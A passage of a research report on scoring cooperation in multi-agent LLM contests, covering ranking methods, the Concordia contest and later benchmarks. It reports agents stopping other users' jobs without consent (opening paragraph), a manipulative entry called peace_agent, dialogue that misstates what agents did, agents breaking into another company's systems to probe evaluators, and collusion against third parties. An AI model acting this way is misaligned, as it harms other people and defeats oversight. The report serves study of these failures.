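But agents can also raise a group score by overriding other people. In the token-budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement or notice between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such takeovers usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, presumably because the takeovers freed tokens for more valuable work. Paliskara and Namchittai used a language model to judge whether the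 other agents had consented and did not check its judgments against human ones, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Averages of individual choices can hide differences in group performance, even when no agent interferes with another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes 24 groups of nine agents that could request resource A, request resource B or wait. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six agents requested A and at least two requested B. When all nine agents in a group saw the same random number, 160 of the 216 agents requested A. When each saw a different number, 158 did, but the requests were better mixed within groups, and the number of groups that completed all their jobs rose to nine.

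### Averages and ranks across games

A contest with several games needs a way to combine them. Suppose three entries have these normalised scores:

| Entry | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Y | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

X wins on the mean because its two excellent results outweigh its two poor ones, much as in the Melting Pot contest, while Y wins on average rank because it never ranks below second.

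The mean depends on how the organisers scaled the games. If the best baseline in games 1 and 2 had been 50% further above the worst one, all scores in those games would shrink by a third. The means would be 0.87 for X, 0.92 for Y and 0.83 for Z, so Y would win even though no agent played differently. The ranks wouldn't change, because they depend only on the order of scores within each game.

Ranks achieve this by ignoring how far apart the scores are. In game 1, X's lead of 0.9 over Y and Y's lead of 0.1 over Z each count for one place. If X's scores in games 3 and 4 fell from 0.4 to −5, its average rank would still be 2. A tiny lead that may be due to luck also counts for a full place, unless organisers treat scores within the margin of error as ties.

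Average ranks are also easy to manipulate with extra entries. Suppose X's team submits two slightly weaker copies of X. In games 1 and 2, the copies finish just behind X and push Y down to fourth. In games 3 and 4, they finish behind X and don't change any other entry's rank. X's average rank stays at 2, while Y's worsens from 1.5 to 2.5, so X wins.

A geometric mean takes the size of each score into account but penalises uneven results, giving X 0.89, Y 1.1 and Z 1.0. Like Nash welfare, it handles zeros and negative numbers badly, and normalised scores can be negative. Requiring a minimum score in every game is easier to explain, though organisers have to justify the minimum they choose.

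To make games comparable, it is safer with language models to rescale the results afterwards than to rescale the payoffs that agents see. In standard game theory, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number should not change how players act. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five language models in 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games and found that the scale changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models.

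### Elo

The Elo system gives each entry *i* a rating rᵢ and predicts that it will beat entry *j* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls after each comparison, and both change more when the result is unexpected. Organisers can use Elo in a contest with several games by counting a higher score in a game as a win.

A single rating per entry cannot represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Suppose the three finish nine games in these orders:

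| Order | Games |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 |

A beats B by 7 games to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A wins 11 of its 18 games and the others win 8 each, so Elo ranks A first, ties B and C, and wrongly predicts that A will usually beat C.

Real programs can also beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls et al., 2018) compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo with another program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second always beat Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. The Elo ratings wrongly predicted that the second version would beat the first and that the first would beat Zen.

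Near-identical entries can distort Elo ratings too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, the ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time. Duplicating a game also affects the ratings, because each copy adds another set of comparisons.

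### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging* to deal with duplicates. In an imaginary contest, one player chooses an entry, or a mixture of entries, to get a high score, while another chooses a game, or a mixture of games, to keep that score low. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its choice. The proportions in the second player's equilibrium mixture are the weights used to average each entry's scores. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most even one.

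With the current scores for X, Y and Z, Nash averaging puts 43.75% of the weight on games 1 and 2 and 56.25% on games 3 and 4. X and Y then both average 1.1, and Z averages 1.0. Adding a duplicate of game 1 would raise X's ordinary mean to 1.36 but leave its Nash average at 1.1.

Redundant copies can change Nash averages, although Balduzzi and colleagues state that they make no difference. If organisers duplicate game 3 instead, X's Nash average drops to 1.04. Equal weights on all five games now keep the best entry's score at 1.1, the lowest any weights can achieve, so the method uses them and counts the copy in full.

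When entries play each other directly, both imaginary players choose entries. In the nine-game cycle, the weights are about 32% for A, 10% for B and 58% for C, and all three entries tie. Copies of an entry share its weight. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three agents that each beat one rival and lose to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Adding a second copy of C gives B the highest ordinary average, because B beats both copies. Under Nash averaging, all the agents still tie.

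The method can give most of the evidence no weight. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents that had played 54 Atari games, and it put all the weight on four games. After they added human scores and a random player, it again used four games, only one of which was among the first four. In a cooperation contest, it might base the ranking on a few scenarios that the leading entries find hard, whether or not those scenarios have much to do with cooperation. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that organisers lose control over how much each game counts.

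### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each game as a voter that ranks the entries. Organisers then don't need to normalise scores, and can choose among established voting rules.

**Copeland's method** compares every pair of entries. An entry gets 1 point for each rival against which it wins more games than it loses, and half a point for each tie. In the example, Y gets 1.5 points, X gets 1 and Z gets 0.5. In the nine-game cycle, every entry gets 1 point, so all three tie. Copies can change the winner. After X's team adds its two weaker copies, X has 3 points and Y has 2.5.

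**Ranked pairs** accepts pairwise victories in order from most to least decisive, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the nine-game example, it accepts A's win over B and B's win over C, then skips C's narrower win over A, so the ranking is A, B, C. Adding near-identical copies of an entry cannot change whether one of that group wins or, if none does, which other entry wins.

**Maximal lotteries** gives each entry a probability of being chosen. An entry drawn with these probabilities wins, on average, at least as many games as it loses against an entry drawn with any other set of probabilities. If one entry beats every rival, it gets 100%. In the cycle, A gets 33%, B 11% and C 56%. C gets the most because it beats A, whose strongest result is against the weak B. Copies of an entry share its probability and leave the other entries' probabilities unchanged. For a full ranking, Lanctot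 and colleagues remove every entry with a positive probability and repeat the procedure with the rest.

| Method | Cycles | Duplicated games | Near-identical entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Hidden by single ratings | Count again | Can change the ratings |
| Nash averaging | Entries in the cycle can tie | Often share a weight | Often share a weight |
| Copeland | Entries in the cycle can tie | Count again | Can change the winner |
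| Ranked pairs | Drops the weakest result | Count again | Winner is protected |
| Maximal lotteries | Splits the probability | Count again | Share a probability |

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to count duplicated games again because organisers may want to give an important game more weight. But organisers then have to check for accidental duplicates. If they include game 1 twice, X beats both Y and Z by three games to two, and all three voting methods put X first.

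In Diplomacy, seven people negotiate, form alliances and break them. In one test, Lanctot and colleagues used results from about 28,000 games to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's method made the fewest errors of the methods compared, which included Elo. A ranking can therefore help predict who will win, but these rankings can't be used to tell whether the winners kept their promises, because the data recorded only how much territory each player held at the end.

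### Why better rankings can't detect harm

All these methods rely on the scores the organisers give them. Suppose one entry removes the third player in every game and gets a focal score of 4, while a peaceful entry gets 3. The first entry has the higher mean and the better average rank, and it wins every pairwise comparison, so it comes first under Elo, Nash averaging and all three voting methods. The Concordia organisers found the same top three agents under several ranking methods. This is good evidence that the choice of method did not decide the top places, but it is not good evidence that the scores measured cooperation.

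Treating the players as voters instead of the games would not solve the problem either. The two focal players score higher under removal (4 instead of 3) and the background player scores lower (0 instead of 3), so removal wins two votes to one. Votes don't record the size of the loss, and the focal players are always the majority in resident mode.

Organisers could instead rank each game by total welfare or Nash welfare, and the peaceful entry would beat ordinary removal under every method. Or they could keep the focal score but first exclude entries that do too much harm. For example, they might require that in every game, cooperative bots earn at least 80% as much alongside the entry as they do alongside a neutral group. An entry that removes peaceful strangers would fail this requirement.

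## The Concordia contest as a redesigned test

The organisers of the next contest, in 2024, mainly changed the scenarios, rather than changing the score through welfare measures or harm limits. They tried to build games in which an agent could do well only by cooperating, so that even an entrant who only wanted to win would have to design a cooperative agent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS with Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities. In its abstract, *The Concordia Contest* describes the organisers' plan to score agents on how skilfully they cooperated, particularly with new co-players in held-out scenarios.

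### A world made of text

Concordia agents read and write text instead of moving around a grid as Melting Pot agents do. A language model acts as the game master, as a person would in a tabletop role-playing game. It describes the situation to each agent, the agent answers in ordinary prose with what it says or tries to do, and the game master decides what happens. A scoring component, also based on a language model, turns the outcome into points.

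*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes five games. Before the contest, the organisers tagged each one with the skills they expected it to require:

| Game | What the players do | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then choose moves in small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behavior, convention following, calculation |
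| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, and pubs sometimes close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning wages | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behavior, calculation |
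| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own villagers | Persuasion, negotiation |

Entrants wrote the code around a model rather than training one. This code could store memories, do calculations and choose which prompts to send to the model. All entries used the same small model, Gemma 2, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. The organisers wanted to stop teams with large budgets from gaining an advantage by using better models.

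Each agent also received a life history, with memories, a personality and a social position that its designer did not know in advance. The organisers call this a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it.

During development, entrants could submit an agent once every 24 hours and see its score in public scenarios. For the evaluation, the organisers first ran all the entries in held-out scenarios with hidden bots, then had the leading entries play with one another.

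### Which Melting Pot faults the changes address

| Change | Melting Pot fault | What entrants could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Games that should reward only mutual gain | Agents could raise the focal score by harming others | Profit from other players' mistakes in some scenarios |
| New places, times, characters and group sizes | Teams wrote separate programs or reward lists for four known games | Prepare for the five basic games, which were public |
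| Free text instead of a few fixed moves | Programs could use fixed routines and opening signals | Look for copies of their agent in other ways |
| One shared model | Teams could spend as much as they liked on training | Gain by managing a weak model better than others |
| A final among the leading entries | Agents met only the organisers' bots | Tune their agents to the kinds of bots used in the first stage |

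The first change matters most because it is the only one aimed directly at exploitation. If it works, organisers can rank each entry by its own returns without encouraging harm.

The organisers describe the contest inconsistently, however. They write at one point that they guaranteed cooperation-eliciting games and cooperative populations in both phases. Later they write that *most* combinations had these properties, and that some evaluation scenarios deliberately included uncooperative players. They also mention opportunities to exploit irrational behavior in the test scenarios.

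Uncooperative bots are useful because they show whether an agent lets others take advantage of it. But an entry that profits from a confused partner may score as well as one that reaches a deal good for both sides. Finding out how often this happened would require checking each scenario.

### Two accounts of the score

The organisers also describe the score in two ways. Their formal protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who adopt cooperative strategies. In their account of the contest, they use individual returns, reasoning that agents needed to cooperate skilfully to do well individually. In the original announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, the Cooperative AI Foundation likewise told entrants that it would rank them by average returns in modes such as self-play and cross-play.

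An invented strike shows why the difference matters. Five workers each decide whether to strike. If at least four do, everyone gains 3 points from higher pay. Anyone who works that day also earns 1 point. One of the five is the focal agent:

| Other workers on strike | Focal agent's choice | Its return | Share of workers cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | Strike | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 of 4 | Work | 1 | 0.6 |
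| 4 of 4 | Strike | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 4 | Work | 4 | 0.8 |

When the strike cannot succeed without the focal agent, both scores favour striking. When the other four strike anyway, the agent's return is highest if it keeps working while they win the pay rise. So whether the game elicits cooperation depends on how many bots strike, even though the rules stay the same. Over several days, the other workers might punish a free rider, but they would have to notice and respond.

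The share of cooperators has a different weakness, since it depends mostly on the bots when there is one focal agent and many bots. A free rider among four strikers scores 0.8, the same as an agent whose decision to strike made the pay rise possible.

Scoring by individual returns fits most of what the organisers describe, including their averages of "focal-agent performance". If they did use returns, the contest kept Melting Pot's basic score and relied on scenario design to prevent gaming.

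### Modest scores

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page lists 197 participants and 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for the final evaluation, which used 14 held-out scenarios.

The organisers rescaled each scenario's scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 the highest. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one did not depend on how well the baselines played. The average agent scored 0.426. Averages varied widely between scenarios, with several above 0.5 and one close to 0.9.

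An average of 0.426 does not mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation, because even a perfectly cooperative agent might score below 1. This would happen if the organisers set the limits for some scenarios by what one player could possibly earn. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, for example, those limits would be 0 and 5 points. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 each, which is 0.6 on this scale, and a player can reach 1 only by exploiting its partner.

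Comparing agents with a baseline avoids this problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that 15 submissions did better than its highest baseline or preset agent. In the organisers' statistical model, only five were significantly better than the rational_agent baseline. These figures are compatible because 15 entries ranked above rational_agent, but most were too close to it for 14 scenarios to separate them reliably.

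### What persuasion measured

Agents did worse in scenarios tagged with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behavior, and each tag lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers then estimated ability profiles using the same method as the later Melting Pot analysis. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior, which means recognising uncooperative acts and sanctioning them appropriately.

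The organisers fixed the tags before they saw any entries, so they could not choose definitions that suited the results. Their profiles also included the game and the resident or visitor role, whereas the later Melting Pot analysis could not include the game. But they again dropped every tag that did not correlate negatively with scores, so the profiles may omit skills that the entrants had mastered.

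The tags also overlap heavily with the games. Persuasion applies to all four games other than Haggling, so if each scenario carried its game's tags, an agent with a high "persuasion" ability may simply have done better in those games than in Haggling. Adding a term for each game does not solve this, because a low score outside Haggling could still come from either the persuasion tag or the games themselves. Discouraging antisocial behavior applies to only two games, Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, so an agent's score on it could also reflect something else they share, such as the need to calculate payoffs.

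The organisers take the negative effects of the tags as a sign that the benchmark tests cooperation. Low scores show that these scenarios were hard for the agents, but a hard scenario can still reward exploitation.

Their analysis of the agents' conversations is more direct evidence. They had a language model rate each agent from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency, and higher ratings correlated with higher returns. This suggests that cooperative behavior often helped agents, although the ratings depend on how well the model could judge what happened.

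One published example raises doubts about that. An agent playing a merchant called Maeve tells a customer that she paid two coins for each apple, then offers them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. The language model's summary praises her flexibility and cooperative intent. Maeve was either selling at a loss or lying about what she had paid, but the summary mentions neither possibility. Entrants also complained that their agents often said one thing and did another, so ratings based on dialogue could overstate how cooperatively an agent acted.

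### From first place to last

An entry called in2ai_megamind led the first stage but came last in the final, below the baseline. Another, taehun_cgcal, rose from fourth place to win the contest.

The raw Elo ratings exaggerate the leader's fall. In each stage the ratings average 1500, but the final included only five strong entries and the baseline. A fairer comparison subtracts 56 points from each finalist's first-stage rating, so that the six also average 1500 there. This leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted chances of winning, unchanged:

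| Agent | First-stage Elo | First-stage Elo, adjusted | Final Elo | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1532 | 1433 | −99 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1521 | 1538 | +17 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1510 | 1476 | −34 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1508 | 1561 | +53 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1506 | 1533 | +27 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1421 | 1459 | +38 |

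In2ai_megamind dropped by about 99 points instead of 155, which is still a large fall. Its first-stage rating implied a 65% chance of beating the baseline in any one comparison, and its final rating implied 46%. Against taehun_cgcal, its predicted chance fell from 53% to 32%.

The Elo order at the top of the first stage meant little, since the leader, in2ai_megamind, had only a 54% predicted chance of beating the fifth-place entry. But in2ai_megamind also led under Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an entry usually beats. It scored 25 out of 25, so it usually beat even the entries that later finished above it.

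One possible explanation is the design of the entries. The in2ai_megamind team gave its agent several "expert" personalities, and the agent chose whichever best countered its opponents. Taehun Cha, who built taehun_cgcal, wanted it to look for common ground with other agents while still considering its own expected profit. An agent that is good at countering simple bots may have trouble with capable agents, while one that looks for common ground may benefit from meeting others that can find it too. But this explanation is based on only two agents in one tournament, and nobody has tested it by removing these features and rerunning the final.

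In2ai_megamind's last place also depends on the ranking method. Elo put it below super_agent and the baseline, but all three voting methods put it fourth in the final, and under Copeland's method it beat both of those agents. This can happen when an agent wins narrowly and loses heavily. For example, if the organisers compared each pair of finalists ten times, in2ai_megamind could beat super_agent and the baseline 6–4 but lose 2–8 to each of the other three, for 18 wins out of 50. If the baseline lost 4–6 to everyone, it would have 20 wins. A rating based on all the comparisons would put the baseline higher, although it lost to in2ai_megamind directly.

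### What counts as a win?

The organisers say only that their Elo ratings are based on "pairwise win–loss records". They don't explain what counted as a win, which matters a lot in a cooperation contest.

The Concordia organizers could have compared two entries by their scores in separate runs of the same scenario, or by their scores when playing in the same game. With separate runs, an agent that earned 3 by cooperating would beat one that earned 1 because it provoked its partners. In a shared Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators would tie at 3–3, two defectors would tie at 1–1, and a defector would beat a cooperator 5–0. A defector would therefore never lose a comparison within the same game, however much defecting reduced everyone's points.

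In the first stage, the Elo order closely matched the order of the agents' average scores, which suggests that the organisers compared scores from the same scenarios. In the final, the entries played each other, so the organisers could have compared scores within a game. They should publish the exact procedure, because the ratings would be much weaker evidence of cooperation if entries could win by holding down their rivals' scores.

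### Who reached the final?

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* states in some places that the top five entries advanced to the final and in others that the top six did. The published results include the five highest-rated entries and rational_agent, which had ranked sixteenth, but not the sixth-ranked entry, larg_best_option_agent. Most likely, five entries qualified and the organisers added rational_agent as a baseline for comparison.

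The paper also states that taehun_cgcal was never in the top five during the first stage, but in its own tables the agent ranked fourth by both Elo and maximal lotteries and tied for second with another entry by Copeland's method. It ranked eighth by ranked pairs and thirteenth by an experimental method that treats every run separately.

With either of those last two methods, the eventual winner would have missed a five-entry final. Xaurish_v2v_agent was third by maximal lotteries and tied for second by Copeland's method, but seventh by Elo, and it did not qualify. Larg_best_option_agent missed the final by four Elo points. In the final, all the published methods give the same top three, so the choice of method probably affected who reached the final more than who won it.

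### Entrants still chased the score

After the contest, 20 teams answered a survey. Teams regularly checked the public leaderboard, studied the leading agents and changed their own strategies in response. Many tried to guess how rival agents worked from their names. A few gave their agents misleading or uninformative names to make copying harder.

Copying a successful design can spread good ideas and is not gaming in itself. But if many teams copy from the agents that lead in the public scenarios, their own agents may all depend on the same features of those scenarios. One benefit of the leaderboard's volatility was that several teams responded by aiming for consistent results instead of occasional high scores.

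The most openly hostile design was peace_agent. Its developers wrote that it manipulated opponents' reasoning by repeating their stated actions with selective changes, exploiting weaknesses in how language models use recent input. They described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", although the organisers had designed it to reward mutual gain. No agent of that name appears in the published ranking, so it is unclear whether the manipulation improved its score.

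Some entrants complained that measures such as Elo did not always match their intuitive idea of cooperation. The survey also found that teams that rated their programming skills higher tended to rank much better. The correlation between self-rated skill and final rank was −0.95 for experience with open-source code and −0.81 for programming, where a negative correlation means that teams with higher self-ratings tended to place better. It was +0.20 for game theory and +0.48 for experience with language models. These are self-assessments from at most 20 teams, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they are consistent with a contest in which writing reliable code mattered more than understanding social dilemmas.

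In all these cases, people designed agents to score well, but language models can also try to find out for themselves how evaluators score them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR identified this as the apparent main motive of agents that broke into another company's systems during a test.

### Overfitting or a weak model?

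Several entrants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. The organisers acknowledge that this may be a sign of overfitting. Their other main explanation for the disappointing results is the model, which sometimes produced irrelevant text, lost track of its goals or acted selfishly when instructed to act otherwise.

A weak model can explain why scores were low overall, but it doesn't easily explain why they dropped, because the same weakness should have held the agents back during development too. Overfitting would explain the drop, but not why most entries barely improved on a simple baseline.

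The drop has other possible causes. The held-out scenarios may have been harder, particularly those with uncooperative players. Entrants also reported that the organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, which disrupted comparisons with earlier scores. A team's best development score is also partly due to luck. If a team submits 20 equally good agents and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the best score will be about 1.87σ too high on average.

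Overfitting and the weak model may also have made each other worse. A small model may not reliably follow a general instruction such as "look for common ground," so designers add detailed prompts until it behaves well in the public scenarios. Those prompts may then fail when the characters or setting change.

Two checks could help separate the causes. The first compares entries with the baseline, rational_agent, which no entrant had tuned. If the baseline scored 0.10 lower in the held-out scenarios than in the public ones and a typical entry scored 0.25 lower, about 0.10 of the entry's drop would come from harder scenarios. The other 0.15 would need a different explanation, such as overfitting. The second check is to run the same entries with a stronger model, which is feasible because the organisers have released the agents' code. If scores rose overall but the gap between public and held-out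 scenarios remained, overfitting would be the likelier cause.

Some results would be ambiguous even with a stronger model. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* argues that complex scenarios make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. An agent may fail in State Formation because it is unwilling to compromise, or because it has forgotten what the other village wanted. Gemma 2 agents failed in the second way often enough that the contest is a poor guide to how willing language-model agents are to cooperate.

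### Successor contests

There does not seem to have been a second Concordia contest. Google DeepMind released a simpler and more flexible version of the software in August 2025. Vezhnevets and Leibo recommend it for building evaluations, among other uses, in *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. But neither Concordia nor Melting Pot is among the 16 competitions that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for this year's conference.

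The closest later contest is *MINDGAMES* (2026), which took place at NeurIPS 2025 and attracted 944 agents from 76 teams. In its three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents exchange messages before each decision. In the other games, they divide troops between battlefields, give teammates one-word clues or try to identify secret enemies. The contest tests social and strategic reasoning more than cooperation.

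Its organisers handled two of Concordia's problems differently. Teams could enter a division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or one that allowed any model, so the agents were not all limited to the same small model. For the final stage, the organisers froze the entries, reset all the ratings and required each agent to play at least 30 or 50 matches, depending on the game.

They still found that some rankings partly measured the wrong thing. In Secret Mafia, the game with hidden enemies, a few agents made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking by surviving their opponents' errors. The Prisoner's Dilemma ranking was less affected by this problem, so it is a more accurate measure of who won, but an agent can win that game by betraying the other two.

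To help with later comparisons, the MINDGAMES organisers released a fixed set of strong entries that rarely made such errors. Researchers can test new agents against them using the same schedule, but there is the usual risk that developers will tune their agents to these public opponents.

A smaller contest in August 2026 covered bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. According to *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, entrants could run their agents live against other agents and people. The human players' results need to count too, as in any mixed-motive test with people.

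### Stronger models in simpler games

Experiments from 2026 suggest that better models alone would not have made the Concordia agents cooperative. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a benchmark in which six language models play social dilemmas with one another. In one-shot games without supporting rules, the models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Recent models consistently defected, with or without extended reasoning.

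Misunderstanding the game probably does not explain why these models defected. A capable agent maximizing its own score will work out that defecting raises that score in a one-shot dilemma, while a weaker one might cooperate out of confusion or habit.

Tewolde and colleagues then kept the models and the underlying games the same but added rules that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common over time:

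| Added rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Players see a partner's record and the records of its past partners | 0.227 | |
| Players see only a partner's own record | 0.321 | |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

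An example contract shows how the last rule works. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that player 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3 points, more than the 1 for defecting. A selfish player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

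The Concordia organisers wanted their scenarios to have this property, and CoopEval shows how much can depend on it. If researchers reran the Concordia entries with a stronger model, the agents would probably cooperate more skilfully in scenarios where cooperation scored best, but they might become better at exploitation in scenarios that rewarded it.

Contracts and mediators can also help a group cooperate at someone else's expense. In the invented three-player example, the two focal players could agree to remove the third and share the gains. A benchmark that scored only the contract's members would count this as a success. Tewolde raises the same concern about collusion and is now studying whether rules that support useful cooperation also make it easier for agents to harm third parties.
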